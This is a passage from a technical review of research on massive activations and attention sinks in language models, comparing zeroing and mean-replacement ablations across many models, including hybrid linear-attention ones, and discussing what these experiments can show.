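In a text of 100 tokens where the first has a length of 2,968 and the other 99 each have a length of 32, the first direction accounts for at least 98.9% of the total squared length, even with $\alpha = 0$. If the massive activations are removed and the first token's length also drops to 32, this minimum falls to 1%.

Consistent with the theory, removing the feed-forward update to the BOS token in LLaMA3-8B kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, whereas it normally dropped to 0.02 bits. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations develop in more than one stage, and eliminating the compression required removing every stage. Across models, layer-by-layer changes in the length of the BOS token's vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and, more weakly, at 0.58 with changes in the number of sink heads.

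The team developed a theory of three phases from these results. Early layers mix information broadly, middle layers compress it and stop mixing, and late layers refine it for the next prediction. To support the theory, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's hidden states, and these performed best between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, where compression is strongest. Next-token predictions read directly from the hidden states kept improving until the last layer.

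The ablation measured entropy, sinks and the length of the BOS token, but not prediction, so these results don't show that losing the compression ruins prediction. Also, the theorem concerns the relative lengths of the rows, but RMSNorm gives every row the same length before it enters a block. One very long row can make the whole matrix look compressed while the hidden states of the other 99 tokens remain as varied as before. This compression reliably indicates massive activations, but it can affect later blocks only through the changed direction of the spike token.

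The entropy measurements could help test the over-mixing account. If ordinary tokens became nearly identical after the ablation, the matrix would again have one dominant direction and low entropy. However, the paper describes its scale both as bits and as normalized entropy. On a normalized scale, 0.5 would be half the maximum, which would count against a severe collapse. If the unit is bits, 0.5 means that at least about 89% of the squared length still lies in one direction, so a collapse is possible. Measuring the similarity of the ordinary tokens alone would avoid this problem.

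### Distance from nonlinearity boundaries

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, look at the feed-forward computation instead of attention. Their theory uses networks with ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches between the two cases where $w^\top x + b = 0$. This boundary is a flat surface in the space of possible inputs, and the distance from an input $x$ to it is

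$$\mathrm{dist}(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

If one entry of $x$ is very large, it usually dominates the sum $w^\top x$ and pushes the input far from the boundary. A small change elsewhere in $x$ then can't switch the neuron on or off. The team argues that this is how massive activations make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input.

Local complexity measures how close an input is to boundaries. It is the number of boundaries that separate 24 points placed around the input, counted as the points pass through the network. The "consistency" in the table below is the percentage of predictions that stay the same after tiny input changes chosen to alter them. The three models are a small image model (ViT Tiny), a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M.

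| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Top 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Top 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| | Top 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
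| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Zeroing the largest activations cut the small GPT's accuracy by more than half and Pythia's by about half. Zeroing random activations changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Local complexity rose in all three models, as the theory predicts.

Removing the activations raised local complexity and lowered accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish that the first effect caused the second. Local complexity rose by about 30% in both ViT Tiny and Pythia 160M, yet ViT Tiny lost about a sixth of its accuracy and Pythia lost half. A network close to many boundaries is easy to disturb, but that alone doesn't make its predictions wrong on undisturbed inputs.

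The comparison with LLaMA-2 is also difficult because the large activations in the small GPT and the Pythia models occur on all tokens. Fahradyan and colleagues expect this, since every token in these models makes a prediction and the feed-forward blocks treat each token separately. Values that are large at every token are more like outlier features than the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B. Most tokens in LLaMA2-7B have no massive activations to keep them away from boundaries, yet zeroing the massive activations on other tokens ruins their predictions. The researchers acknowledge that LLaMA-2 is different and suggest studying its robustness separately.

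Their mathematical guarantee does not carry over easily either. For one layer, it requires a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies two conditions for the massive entry $k$ and every neuron $i$:

$$\|x_{-k}\| < \eta\,|x_k| \quad\text{and}\quad |w_{i,k}| > \eta\,\|w_{i,-k}\|,$$

where $x_{-k}$ and $w_{i,-k}$ are the vectors without entry $k$. The first token of LLaMA2-7B has a second massive activation of 1,507 beside the first of 2,557, so $\eta$ must be larger than 0.59. Every neuron would then need a weight in dimension $k$ that is more than 0.59 times the combined length of its other weights. If a neuron's 4,096 weights were equal in size, the ratio would be only 0.016.

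The paper states that the theory also leaves out attention and normalization. With RMSNorm, part of the argument still applies to the spike token itself. A change of length 1 in its ordinary entries becomes a change of about 0.02 after normalization when the massive activations are present, and about 2 when they are gone. Massive activations therefore make a spike token's keys and values less sensitive to small changes. In LLaMA-2, however, that stability would have to help other tokens through attention, which the theory does not cover.

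### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. The over-mixing account builds on the arithmetic of attention, because attention that leaves the sink must go to other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues include this account in their theory, in which the same massive activations compress the matrix and stop the mixing. The effect described in the work on nonlinearity boundaries may well occur in the same networks, but the evidence for it comes mainly from models whose large activations appear on every token.

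Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that attention sinks can concentrate the gradients that training uses to adjust a network's weights. This may help explain why massive activations form, but it is compatible with any account of the effects of removing them later.

The main disagreement is about how massive activations support sinks. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, massive activations produce a constant key that is easy to separate from other keys. But deleting a value vector restored sinks, which suggests that an unsuitable value can also prevent a sink. A network may need both a recognizable key and a harmless value to form a sink, and massive activations provide both.

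Over-mixing is the most plausible explanation of the collapse in LLaMA-2 because it accounts for how an edit to one token can harm predictions at thousands of others, but this is still an inference. A more direct test would be to zero the massive activations while copying the attention weights from an unedited run into every later layer. If the predictions recovered, the redirected attention would be the main cause. Otherwise, the altered value vector or the spike token's own later computation would have to explain more of the damage.

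## Which models fail and which do not

Setting massive activations to zero ruins LLaMA-2, but many other language models still work afterwards. Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on 18 models from eight families and found massive activations in 17 of them. Zeroing ruined six of these 17 models, moderately harmed three and had little or no effect on the other eight.

### How the replication worked

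Owen and colleagues ran every model with and without a BOS token, which the original experiments had left out. They made the same single edit as Mingjie Sun and colleagues and measured perplexity on the same three datasets. Their texts had 4,096 tokens, or fewer for GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B, which can't process that many.

Owen and colleagues calculated the means differently. They say the original code took the positions of massive activations from one example sentence. They instead ran 100 samples from RedPajama through each model, located all the massive activations, and calculated one mean for those on the first token and another for those on later tokens. They then located the massive activations in the test texts and replaced each with the mean for its group.

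Separate means are necessary because the values can differ greatly in size. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the same feature dimension held 2,622 on one spike token and probably 802 on the other. A shared mean of 1,712 would be off by about 900 for both. This error might do little harm in this model, because the shared mean in the other dimension would be 1,012. That keeps the ratio between the two dimensions at about 1.69, and RMSNorm preserves little besides this ratio. Other models may not have the same ratio at both positions.

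Owen and colleagues call massive activations "detrimental" if suppressing them harms the model. The word is easy to misread because the harm comes from removing the activations.

### Three degrees of damage

The table gives perplexity on WikiText with a BOS token. The last column shows how much zeroing raised the average loss.

| Effect of zeroing | Model | Original | Set to zero | Rise in loss (nats) |
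|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 54.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 15.5 |
| | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.8 |
| | OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.7 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 |
| | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 6.5 |
| Moderate harm | Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 3.2 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.5 |
| | Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.3 |
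| Little or none | Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| | Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.04 |
| | Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.01 |
| | GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 0.00 |
| | OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0.00 |
| | Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 0.00 |

Replacing the massive activations with their mean left the WikiText perplexity of 16 of these models unchanged to two decimal places. The remaining model, Gemma-3-4B, is more sensitive, as its results without a BOS token (below) show.

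The six collapses differ in severity. After zeroing, the three LLaMA models and OLMo-7B have losses of 8.7 to 9.8 nats per token, which is close to guessing. Mistral-7B has a loss of 17 nats and Gemma-7B has a loss of 56, while uniform guessing would give them losses of about 10.4 and 12.5. These two models still make confident predictions, but the predictions are wrong, so they give the correct token a far lower probability than a random guess would.

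For some models in the last group, zeroing raises perplexity more on other texts. It raised the perplexity of Falcon-2-11B by 7.5% on WikiText but by 20% on the books in PG-19, from 9.87 to 11.86.

The figures for Phi-2 need some caution because its original perplexity is twice that of GPT-2, although Phi-2 is a much larger and newer model. Microsoft designed Phi-2 for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so it probably handled the second half of each 4,096-token text badly even before the edit. But if zeroing had made the model fail on the first half, the average would still have risen, so zeroing probably does Phi-2 no harm. Falcon-7B has the same limit, so the size of its perplexity increase is less certain.

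The results for LLaMA-2-7B also differ from those of 2024, although zeroing ruined the model in both experiments. Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported an infinite perplexity in 2024, whereas Owen and colleagues measured 8,977 with a BOS token and 8,115 without it, so the token doesn't explain the difference. Neither paper gives a reason. One possibility is that the damaged model gave a correct token a probability that the computer rounded to zero, which would make that token's loss, and therefore the average loss over the whole text, infinite. The unmodified model's perplexity also differs, at 5.47 in 2024 and 5.12 in the later runs without a BOS token. Shorter test texts in 2024 could account for this, since a model predicts worse with less context.

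### The BOS token in Gemma

Outside the Gemma family, the BOS token makes little difference. Without it, every non-Gemma model with massive activations stays in the same group of the table. LLaMA-2-7B still fails, and OPT-6.7B is still unharmed.

Without a BOS token, Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models have no massive activations and predict much worse. The table compares their WikiText perplexity after zeroing the massive activations with their perplexity after removing the token.

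| Model | With BOS, original | With BOS, set to zero | Without BOS, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁸ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 122.60 |

Nearly any word in first position becomes a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, but in these Gemma models only the BOS token seems to become one. Their training texts probably all began with BOS, so nothing in training would have taught them to use other first tokens in the same way.

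Losing the massive activations may not fully explain why the models fail without a BOS token. Removing the BOS token raised Gemma-2-9B's loss by about 3 nats, while zeroing the massive activations on that token raised it by only 0.11. Either the model needs something else from the BOS token, or later layers rebuild the massive activations after the edit.

The three Gemma-3 models still have massive activations without a BOS token, but these are much smaller. Perplexity rises from 9.79 to 11.67 in the 1B model, from 6.88 to 8.47 in the 4B model and from 5.49 to 14.35 in the 12B model.

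Mean replacement slightly harms two of these models when the BOS token is missing. It raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 8.47 to 9.00 and of Gemma-3-12B from 14.35 to 14.91. On C4, it increased the loss of Gemma-3-12B by about 0.07 nats per token, more than half of the 0.11-nat increase from zeroing. The values in this model therefore vary enough between texts or tokens to affect its performance slightly.

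One likely reason is that massive activations can occur on many kinds of token, so a single mean for all later positions averages over very different cases. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, Owen and colleagues found them on ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" as well as on first tokens and delimiters. A BOS token also makes the test easier to pass, because the first token is then the same in every text, so its massive activations already equal their mean.

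### Does the pattern across layers predict the damage?

Owen and colleagues did not find a reliable way to predict which models will fail. They noticed a weak pattern in which zeroing tends to harm models more if their massive activations rise quickly in the first few layers, stay almost constant through the middle and fall quickly at the end. The table compares the layer patterns they describe with the effects of zeroing.

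| Model | Largest activations across layers | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fast rise, flat middle, fast fall | Collapse |
| Falcon-7B | Similar, but in slightly more gradual steps | Moderate |
| Falcon-2-11B | Several increases in the middle layers | Little |
| Gemma-7B | A spike in the last layer | Collapse |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B | Upward trend through the network | Moderate |
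| Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B | Upward trend through the network | Little |

LLaMA-2-7B and the two Falcon models fit the pattern. Gemma-7B is an exception, because it collapses without the standard shape. The four models with an upward trend are also hard to explain, because their patterns are similar but their losses rise by anywhere from 0.01 to 3.2 nats. Owen and colleagues suggest that the trend arises because these models normalize both the input and the output of each block.

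The pattern may reflect the experiment more than the models. An edit at one layer removes a massive activation completely only if no later block adds to it. Suppose an early block writes 150 into a feature dimension and later blocks raise the value to 3,000. Zeroing the 150 would still leave 2,850 in the later layers, unless the missing 150 also stopped the later blocks from adding the rest. In the earlier calculation for LLaMA2-7B, shrinking both massive activations by 90% rotated the normalized vector by only 5.5 degrees, so losing 5% of the value should hardly affect attention.

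The repeated increases in Falcon-2-11B look like this kind of growth, as do the multiple stages that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B. Zeroing may therefore seem harmless in some models because the massive activations come back. The size of the activations after the edit would settle this for each model, but Owen and colleagues do not report it.

Regrowth might also explain why Gemma-7B is an exception. A spike in the last layer comes too late for any attention block to use, so it couldn't repair the damage from an earlier edit. If this model's other massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, a single edit would remove them, as it does in LLaMA-2-7B.

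The type of feed-forward block predicts the damage somewhat better. Twelve of the 17 models use gated blocks, which multiply two lists of intermediate numbers, and all six models that collapse are in this group. The other five, GPT-2, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B and the two Falcon models, use ungated blocks, and the most affected of them, Falcon-7B, is only moderately harmed. This makes sense if a gated block can act as a quadratic amplifier and write the whole massive activation in one step, while models with ungated blocks build it up over several layers. But gating alone doesn't make a model fragile, because Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B also use gated blocks and lose very little.

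Learned position vectors may also protect GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B from failure. They let attention heads recognize the first token without massive activations, as heads in GPT2-XL did on texts of one repeated token.

Model size doesn't predict how much zeroing massive activations harms a model. All three LLaMA models, which range from 1 to 7 billion parameters, collapse, while among the Gemma-3 models the middle size is harmed most. The presence of massive activations on ordinary words doesn't predict the harm either, since zeroing does moderate harm to Gemma-3-4B and Falcon-7B but almost none to Gemma-3-12B.

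OLMo-2-7B, the one model without massive activations, has a lower perplexity on WikiText (5.76) than OLMo-7B (7.14), so a language model can predict well without them. Owen and colleagues tried to train other models without massive activations, with mixed results.

### A vision model

Mingjie Sun and colleagues also ran both interventions on CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The model divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. Massive activations first appear at layer 13, always in the same few feature dimensions but on patches that vary from image to image. Their values stayed close to their means across 1,000 images.

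The team set the two largest massive activations at layer 13 to zero or to their mean, then measured the model's accuracy in classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, without further training. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy significantly, while replacing them with their mean had a negligible effect.

In a vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other patch, so no token is isolated like the first token of a language model, which can attend only to itself. The massive activations in CLIP must be nearly constant for some other reason, and replacing them with their means still does little harm.

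Some vision transformers do not have massive activations. In the large version of MAE, a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, one feature dimension is large at every token, so it is closer to an outlier feature than to a massive activation.

### Hybrid models with linear attention

Several recent language models use linear attention, which takes less compute on long texts, in most of their attention layers. Only the remaining attention layers use ordinary softmax attention, so researchers can use these hybrids to test whether massive activations serve softmax attention.

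A linear attention layer stores what it has read in a matrix of fixed size, the state $S_t$. In a standard form, the layer updates the state at token $t$ and computes its output as

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t W_O,$$

where $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's query, key and value as row vectors, $F_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $W_O$ is the output matrix. This form has no softmax, so nothing forces the layer to distribute a fixed amount of attention. If a query matches nothing in the state, the output is close to zero. Such a layer doesn't need an attention sink.

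Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that where massive activations appear depends on where the softmax layers are. They tested five types of linear attention in models with one softmax layer in every twelve. Within each run of linear layers, the sink token's largest activation peaked just before the next softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases. In one model, they traced a massive activation that was written by layer 11. The token served as a sink in the softmax attention of layer 12, and an opposite update in that layer largely cancelled the activation.

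With more softmax layers, the values stayed large between softmax layers, and the pattern began to resemble the long plateau in LLaMA-2. The team observed a similar arrangement in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. This is good evidence that massive activations serve softmax attention in particular.

Su and colleagues ran the zeroing experiment on six smaller research models with 24 layers each. They zeroed the four largest activations of the first token at the input to every softmax layer. Repeating the edit at each of these layers also removes anything that earlier layers have written back. The accuracy figures are averages over ten tasks.

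| Model size | Softmax layers | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, zeroed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 2 | 14.02 | 15.80 | 36.0% | 26.1% |
| 340M | 4 | 14.62 | 17.21 | 35.7% | 23.1% |
| 340M | 8 | 14.60 | 51.68 | 46.6% | 17.0% |
| 1.3B | 2 | 8.52 | 11.88 | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| 1.3B | 4 | 8.52 | 9.31 | 63.6% | 49.6% |
| 1.3B | 8 | 9.49 | 14.72 | 65.4% | 34.8% |

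None of the six models collapses as LLaMA-2-7B does, probably because most layers have no softmax attention to disrupt. The largest increase in loss is about 1.3 nats. Zeroing four random activations left accuracy close to normal in the two models where the team tried it. To separate the effect of size from that of location, the team also looked for four other activations with nearly the same combined size, but found none. The largest alternatives typically had only 7% of the combined size in one model and 17% in the other.

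Zeroing more activations sometimes did less harm. In the 1.3B model with four softmax layers, zeroing two at each site lowered mean accuracy to 44.7%, while zeroing four lowered it only to 49.6%. Normalization may explain this. If the two largest values are zeroed but a third large one remains, RMSNorm scales up the third, and the token gets a strong key that points in an unfamiliar direction. Zeroing all the large values leaves an ordinary vector, which may be less disruptive.

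Su and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from the growth of the token's ordinary entries after normalization. They repeated the edit but kept RMSNorm's original denominator, which prevented this growth. The figures are for the models with eight softmax layers and give mean accuracy on four retrieval tasks, in which a model must find information in a text.

| Model size | Original | Zeroed | Zeroed, original denominator kept |
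|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3B | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Preventing the growth of ordinary entries recovered some of the lost accuracy in the smaller model but made the larger one worse, so this growth is not the main cause of the damage in both models. Both versions of the edit remove the token's distinctive key and value.

Su and colleagues also tested what they call mean replacement on the same two models, but their test differs from the one on LLaMA-2. They replaced each massive activation with the average of its feature dimension over all tokens in the prompt. Most tokens have ordinary values in that dimension, so the average is far smaller than the massive activation. Accuracy on the retrieval tasks fell to 21.9% in both models. This drop is not evidence against the claim that massive activations are fixed, because the replacement did not preserve their typical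 size.

The damage to the hybrids varied widely across tasks. Average accuracy on PIQA's physical-knowledge questions fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but accuracy at finding a piece of information hidden in a long text fell from 80.4% to 24.3%. In the 1.3B model with two softmax layers, it fell from 100% to zero, although perplexity rose only from 8.52 to 11.88. Linear attention is weak at exact recall because its state has a fixed size, so these models probably depend on their few softmax layers to retrieve details.

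A small change in perplexity can accompany a serious loss of ability. In the 340M model with two softmax layers, zeroing one activation at each site raised perplexity by 12.7%, but accuracy at extracting facts from documents fell from 23.0% to 5.6%. Owen and colleagues found a similar rise in perplexity, 11%, for Gemma-2-9B. They reported only perplexity for zeroing, so some of the models that seem almost unharmed may have lost much of their ability to retrieve information from a text.

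## What mean replacement can and cannot show

Mean replacement was almost harmless in every model that zeroing ruined. Mingjie Sun and colleagues inferred from this contrast that massive activations are fixed but important biases. How well the contrast supports this depends on what each edit changes. Zeroing removes a constant, but it also puts the network in a state that did not occur during training. Replacing a nearly constant value with its mean changes so little that it is very unlikely to do much harm.

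### Four ways to replace an activation

Besides zero and the mean, an experimenter can also replace an activation with its value from a different text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe this method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves some of its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the same activations with the saved ones. If the model's prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark.

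Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resampling, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, to zeroing and mean replacement. Resampling lets the experimenter choose which difference between two prompts to test, and it tends to keep the network closer to its normal states. They consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

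Their two prompts both begin with "The", and the first token can attend only to itself, so a massive activation on that token has the same value in both. Copying it from one prompt to the other would change nothing. A resampling test of these activations needs texts that begin with different tokens.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm a replacement can do. Deletion removes information about the text that the network would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network processes the text as if it were a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

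One example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of about 0.69 nats. If an experimenter instead copies in the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns a probability of 100% to the wrong answer, and its loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the component's information helps the classifier.

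To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm. Let $M(x)$ be the model's predictions for text $x$, and $M(x;a)$ its predictions when a component always has the value $a$. The average harm from that constant is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;a)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of predictions departs from the first. The optimal constant $a^*$ minimizes $g$. No other replacement that is independent of the text can do better on average. If a method draws its replacement $A$ at random, its harm is an average of values of $g$, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value:

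$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)].$$

Li and Janson compared the methods on 156 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) of GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zeroing. The table gives this percentage for each method and shows how far each would move the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B. That activation has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141.

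| Method | New value in LLaMA2-7B | Typical change | Harm from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's harm (GPT-2 Small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | 2,560 | 11.1% |
| Mean replacement | 2,557 | 141 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | Value from another text | 199 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | Found by training | Not measured | 100% |

Resampling is a harder test than mean replacement because the original and copied values both vary, which makes the typical difference between them $\sqrt 2$ times as large as the typical difference between the original value and the mean. Mingjie Sun and colleagues used only zero and the mean as replacements, as did Owen and colleagues when they repeated the experiment on 18 models.

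Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to replace a component with when the later computation is linear and the loss is the squared error, but that it can be arbitrarily bad in a nonlinear network. For example, if a component is +1 for half of all texts and −1 for the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Massive activations don't have this problem, since they keep the same sign and stay close to their mean.

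### Information and dependence

Setting the two massive activations in LLaMA2-13B to zero raised its loss on WikiText by about 7.07 nats per token. Replacing each with its average avoided almost all of this increase, even though the averages contain no information about the text. Lost information about the text therefore explains almost none of the increase. The optimal constants could do no more harm than the averages, so searching for them would not change this conclusion.

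These two activations have almost no importance by Li and Janson's measure, because the network performs about as well when a constant replaces them. Setting them to zero makes them look indispensable. The two results are compatible because a network can depend on a value that carries no information about the text. A bias is such a value, and removing one from a trained network can ruin its output.

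In their GPT-2 experiments, Li and Janson never zero a component at the first position. Every input starts with the same padding token, so the component's value at that position can't distinguish one text from another. They regard the position as part of the network's structure, and note that attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal. Excluding it is sensible in an ordinary study of which components carry information, but it leaves out the token on which massive activations most often occur.

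The collapse after zeroing is evidence that the model depends on these activations, but it poorly measures how much the model depends on one exact value. Zero is far from an activation that normally lies near 2,557. Testing wrong but less extreme values would show how far the activation can move before predictions fail.

### How little the mean changes

RMSNorm makes mean replacement an even gentler edit than the activation's standard deviation suggests. Let $a$ and $b$ be the magnitudes of the two massive activations on a token, and let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be small relative changes in them. If the token's other entries are negligible, the normalized vector turns by approximately

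$$\Delta\varphi \approx \frac{ab}{a^2+b^2}\,\lvert\delta_a - \delta_b\rvert$$

radians. Only the difference between the two relative changes matters, because RMSNorm cancels any growth that both values share.

The average values in LLaMA2-7B are 2,557 and 1,507, which make the fraction in the formula about 0.44. The standard deviation of each value is about 5.5% of its average. The table shows how various changes affect the vector that the next attention block receives, before the learned gains are applied.

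| Change to the average pair | Normalized magnitudes | Turn of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 5.5% | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0° |
| Only the larger rises, from 2,557 to 2,698 | 55.9 and 31.2 | 1.3° |
| The larger rises and the smaller falls, each by 5.5% | 56.6 and 29.9 | 2.7° |
| The two exchange magnitudes | 32.5 and 55.1 | 29° |
| Only the smaller becomes zero | 64.0 and 0 | 30.5° |
| Both become zero | 0 and 0 | 89.4° |

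Replacing the two values with their means probably turns the vector by much less than 2 degrees. The turn would typically be about 2 degrees if the values varied independently, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that massive activations on a token keep almost fixed ratios. In LLaMA2-13B, raising the larger value alone by one standard deviation would turn the vector by only 0.3 degrees. So mean replacement mostly removes variation that RMSNorm would have removed anyway.

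We would therefore expect mean replacement to be harmless even in a network that is quite sensitive to the direction of this vector. The experiments include only turns of a few degrees at most and one turn of nearly 90 degrees. Swapping the two magnitudes while keeping each dimension's sign would test an intermediate case, turning the normalized vector by 29 degrees without changing the token's total length. If the swap did little harm to predictions, the model would need something large on the token but not this particular pair of values.

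Mean replacement also can't show that the values must be as large as they are. Shrinking both to a quarter of their normal size would turn the vector by roughly 2 degrees, about as much as independent variation would. For most of the network, replacements four times too small might therefore work as well as the true means. The model seems to require a stable direction after normalization, which is a weaker requirement than the exact values 2,557 and −1,507.

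### Location and the rest of the token

Mean replacement sets a massive activation to a constant value but does not change its location. The experimenter finds the tokens where the model has produced massive activations and writes the mean values there, so the location can still depend on the text. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the position of a single such token could in principle carry up to 12 bits of information, all of which the edit preserves.

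For LLaMA2-13B this doesn't matter, since its massive activations are always on the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the second spike token is the first period or newline, wherever it occurs. Location depends on context in other models too. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* notes that number tokens in LLaMA2-70B have massive activations only in certain contexts, such as dates and years. In the Mistral-7B example from *House of Cards*, adding a BOS token at the start removed the massive activations from the first period.

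Li and Janson call an edit a total ablation only if the replacement is independent of the input. Mean replacement meets this condition when massive activations always occur at the same location, but not when their location depends on how the model responds to the text. A stricter experiment would also fix the location, for instance by writing the means into a token at a preset position and ordinary values into the tokens where massive activations would normally occur. A bias parameter in a linear layer has no location that varies with the text, so the analogy between massive activations and biases is closest for models such as LLaMA2-13B, where the location is fixed.

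Mean replacement also leaves most of the spike token unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, it replaces two of the token's 4,096 entries, and the rest can still differ between texts. RMSNorm makes these other entries very small while the massive activations are present, but they can still matter if a later matrix gives them large weights. After a step-down block cancels the massive activations, the other entries return to a normal size in the next block's input. Replacing two entries therefore can't show that the whole token acts as a constant. Testing that would require replacing the token's entire vector or its keys and values.

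Mean replacement could also miss a dependence on a massive activation's exact size if the token's remaining entries carry the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which either of two components is enough to produce an output, so corrupting only one has no effect. They also mention attention heads that become active when another head is disabled, and cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Similarly, if the activation's exact size and the remaining entries both identified the first word, later blocks could use both and still lose nothing under mean replacement. This is unlikely to be a large effect in LLaMA-2, because RMSNorm leaves later blocks little information about the exact size. Even so, the test shows only that later blocks don't need the variation, and they might still use it.

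### What average scores can hide

Perplexity is based on the average loss over all tokens, so a few large errors can barely change it. On the books in PG-19, mean replacement raised the average loss of LLaMA2-7B by about 0.0023 nats per token. That increase could come from a tiny change at every token, or from one token in a thousand becoming ten times less likely, which adds 2.3 nats to that token's loss. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the second case would mean about four serious errors.

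Perplexity can stay the same after an edit even when the model's predictions change. It depends on the probability of the token that actually came next, and an edit can raise this probability at some positions while lowering it at others. Li and Janson avoid this problem by comparing the full predictions of the edited and original models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so every change adds to the total. Measuring it token by token after mean replacement would show whether the predictions stay the same or only the average score does.

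Accuracy has a similar weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it changes only when the model's output crosses a threshold, so a model can become much less certain while its accuracy stays the same. They recommend using several measures together, including at least one that changes continuously.

Mean-replacement experiments also support conclusions only about the kinds of text tested. Mingjie Sun and colleagues used a reasonable variety for a first study, but none of their tests directly measures whether a model can find one detail in a long text. In hybrid models with linear attention, zeroing harmed this ability far more than it harmed perplexity, so testing it would be a good way to look for rare failures after mean replacement.

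### When zeroing is harmless too

Mean replacement is evidence that an activation is an important bias only if setting the activation to zero harms the model. On its own, it can't distinguish a constant that the model's performance depends on from a value that has little effect on it. In a control by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, zeroing a few median-sized activations did no damage. Replacing them with their means would probably do no damage either, even though they aren't important biases.

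In eight of the 17 models with massive activations that Owen and colleagues tested, including Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, setting these activations to zero works nearly as well as replacing them with their mean. Because zero is also a constant, the unchanged perplexity after mean replacement in these models is not evidence that the activations act as an important bias. The evidence comes from the other nine models, most clearly from the six that collapse when the activations are set to zero.

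If zeroing massive activations doesn't harm a model, that doesn't prove the model has no such bias, since later blocks may rebuild what the edit removed. Shi and colleagues give some evidence that several blocks can contribute to producing massive activations. When they removed the whole feed-forward block from the layer where massive activations emerge in Qwen3-4B, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. When they removed only the normalization before that block, the massive activations lasted through the network but were much smaller.

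### Is the learned constant the best one?

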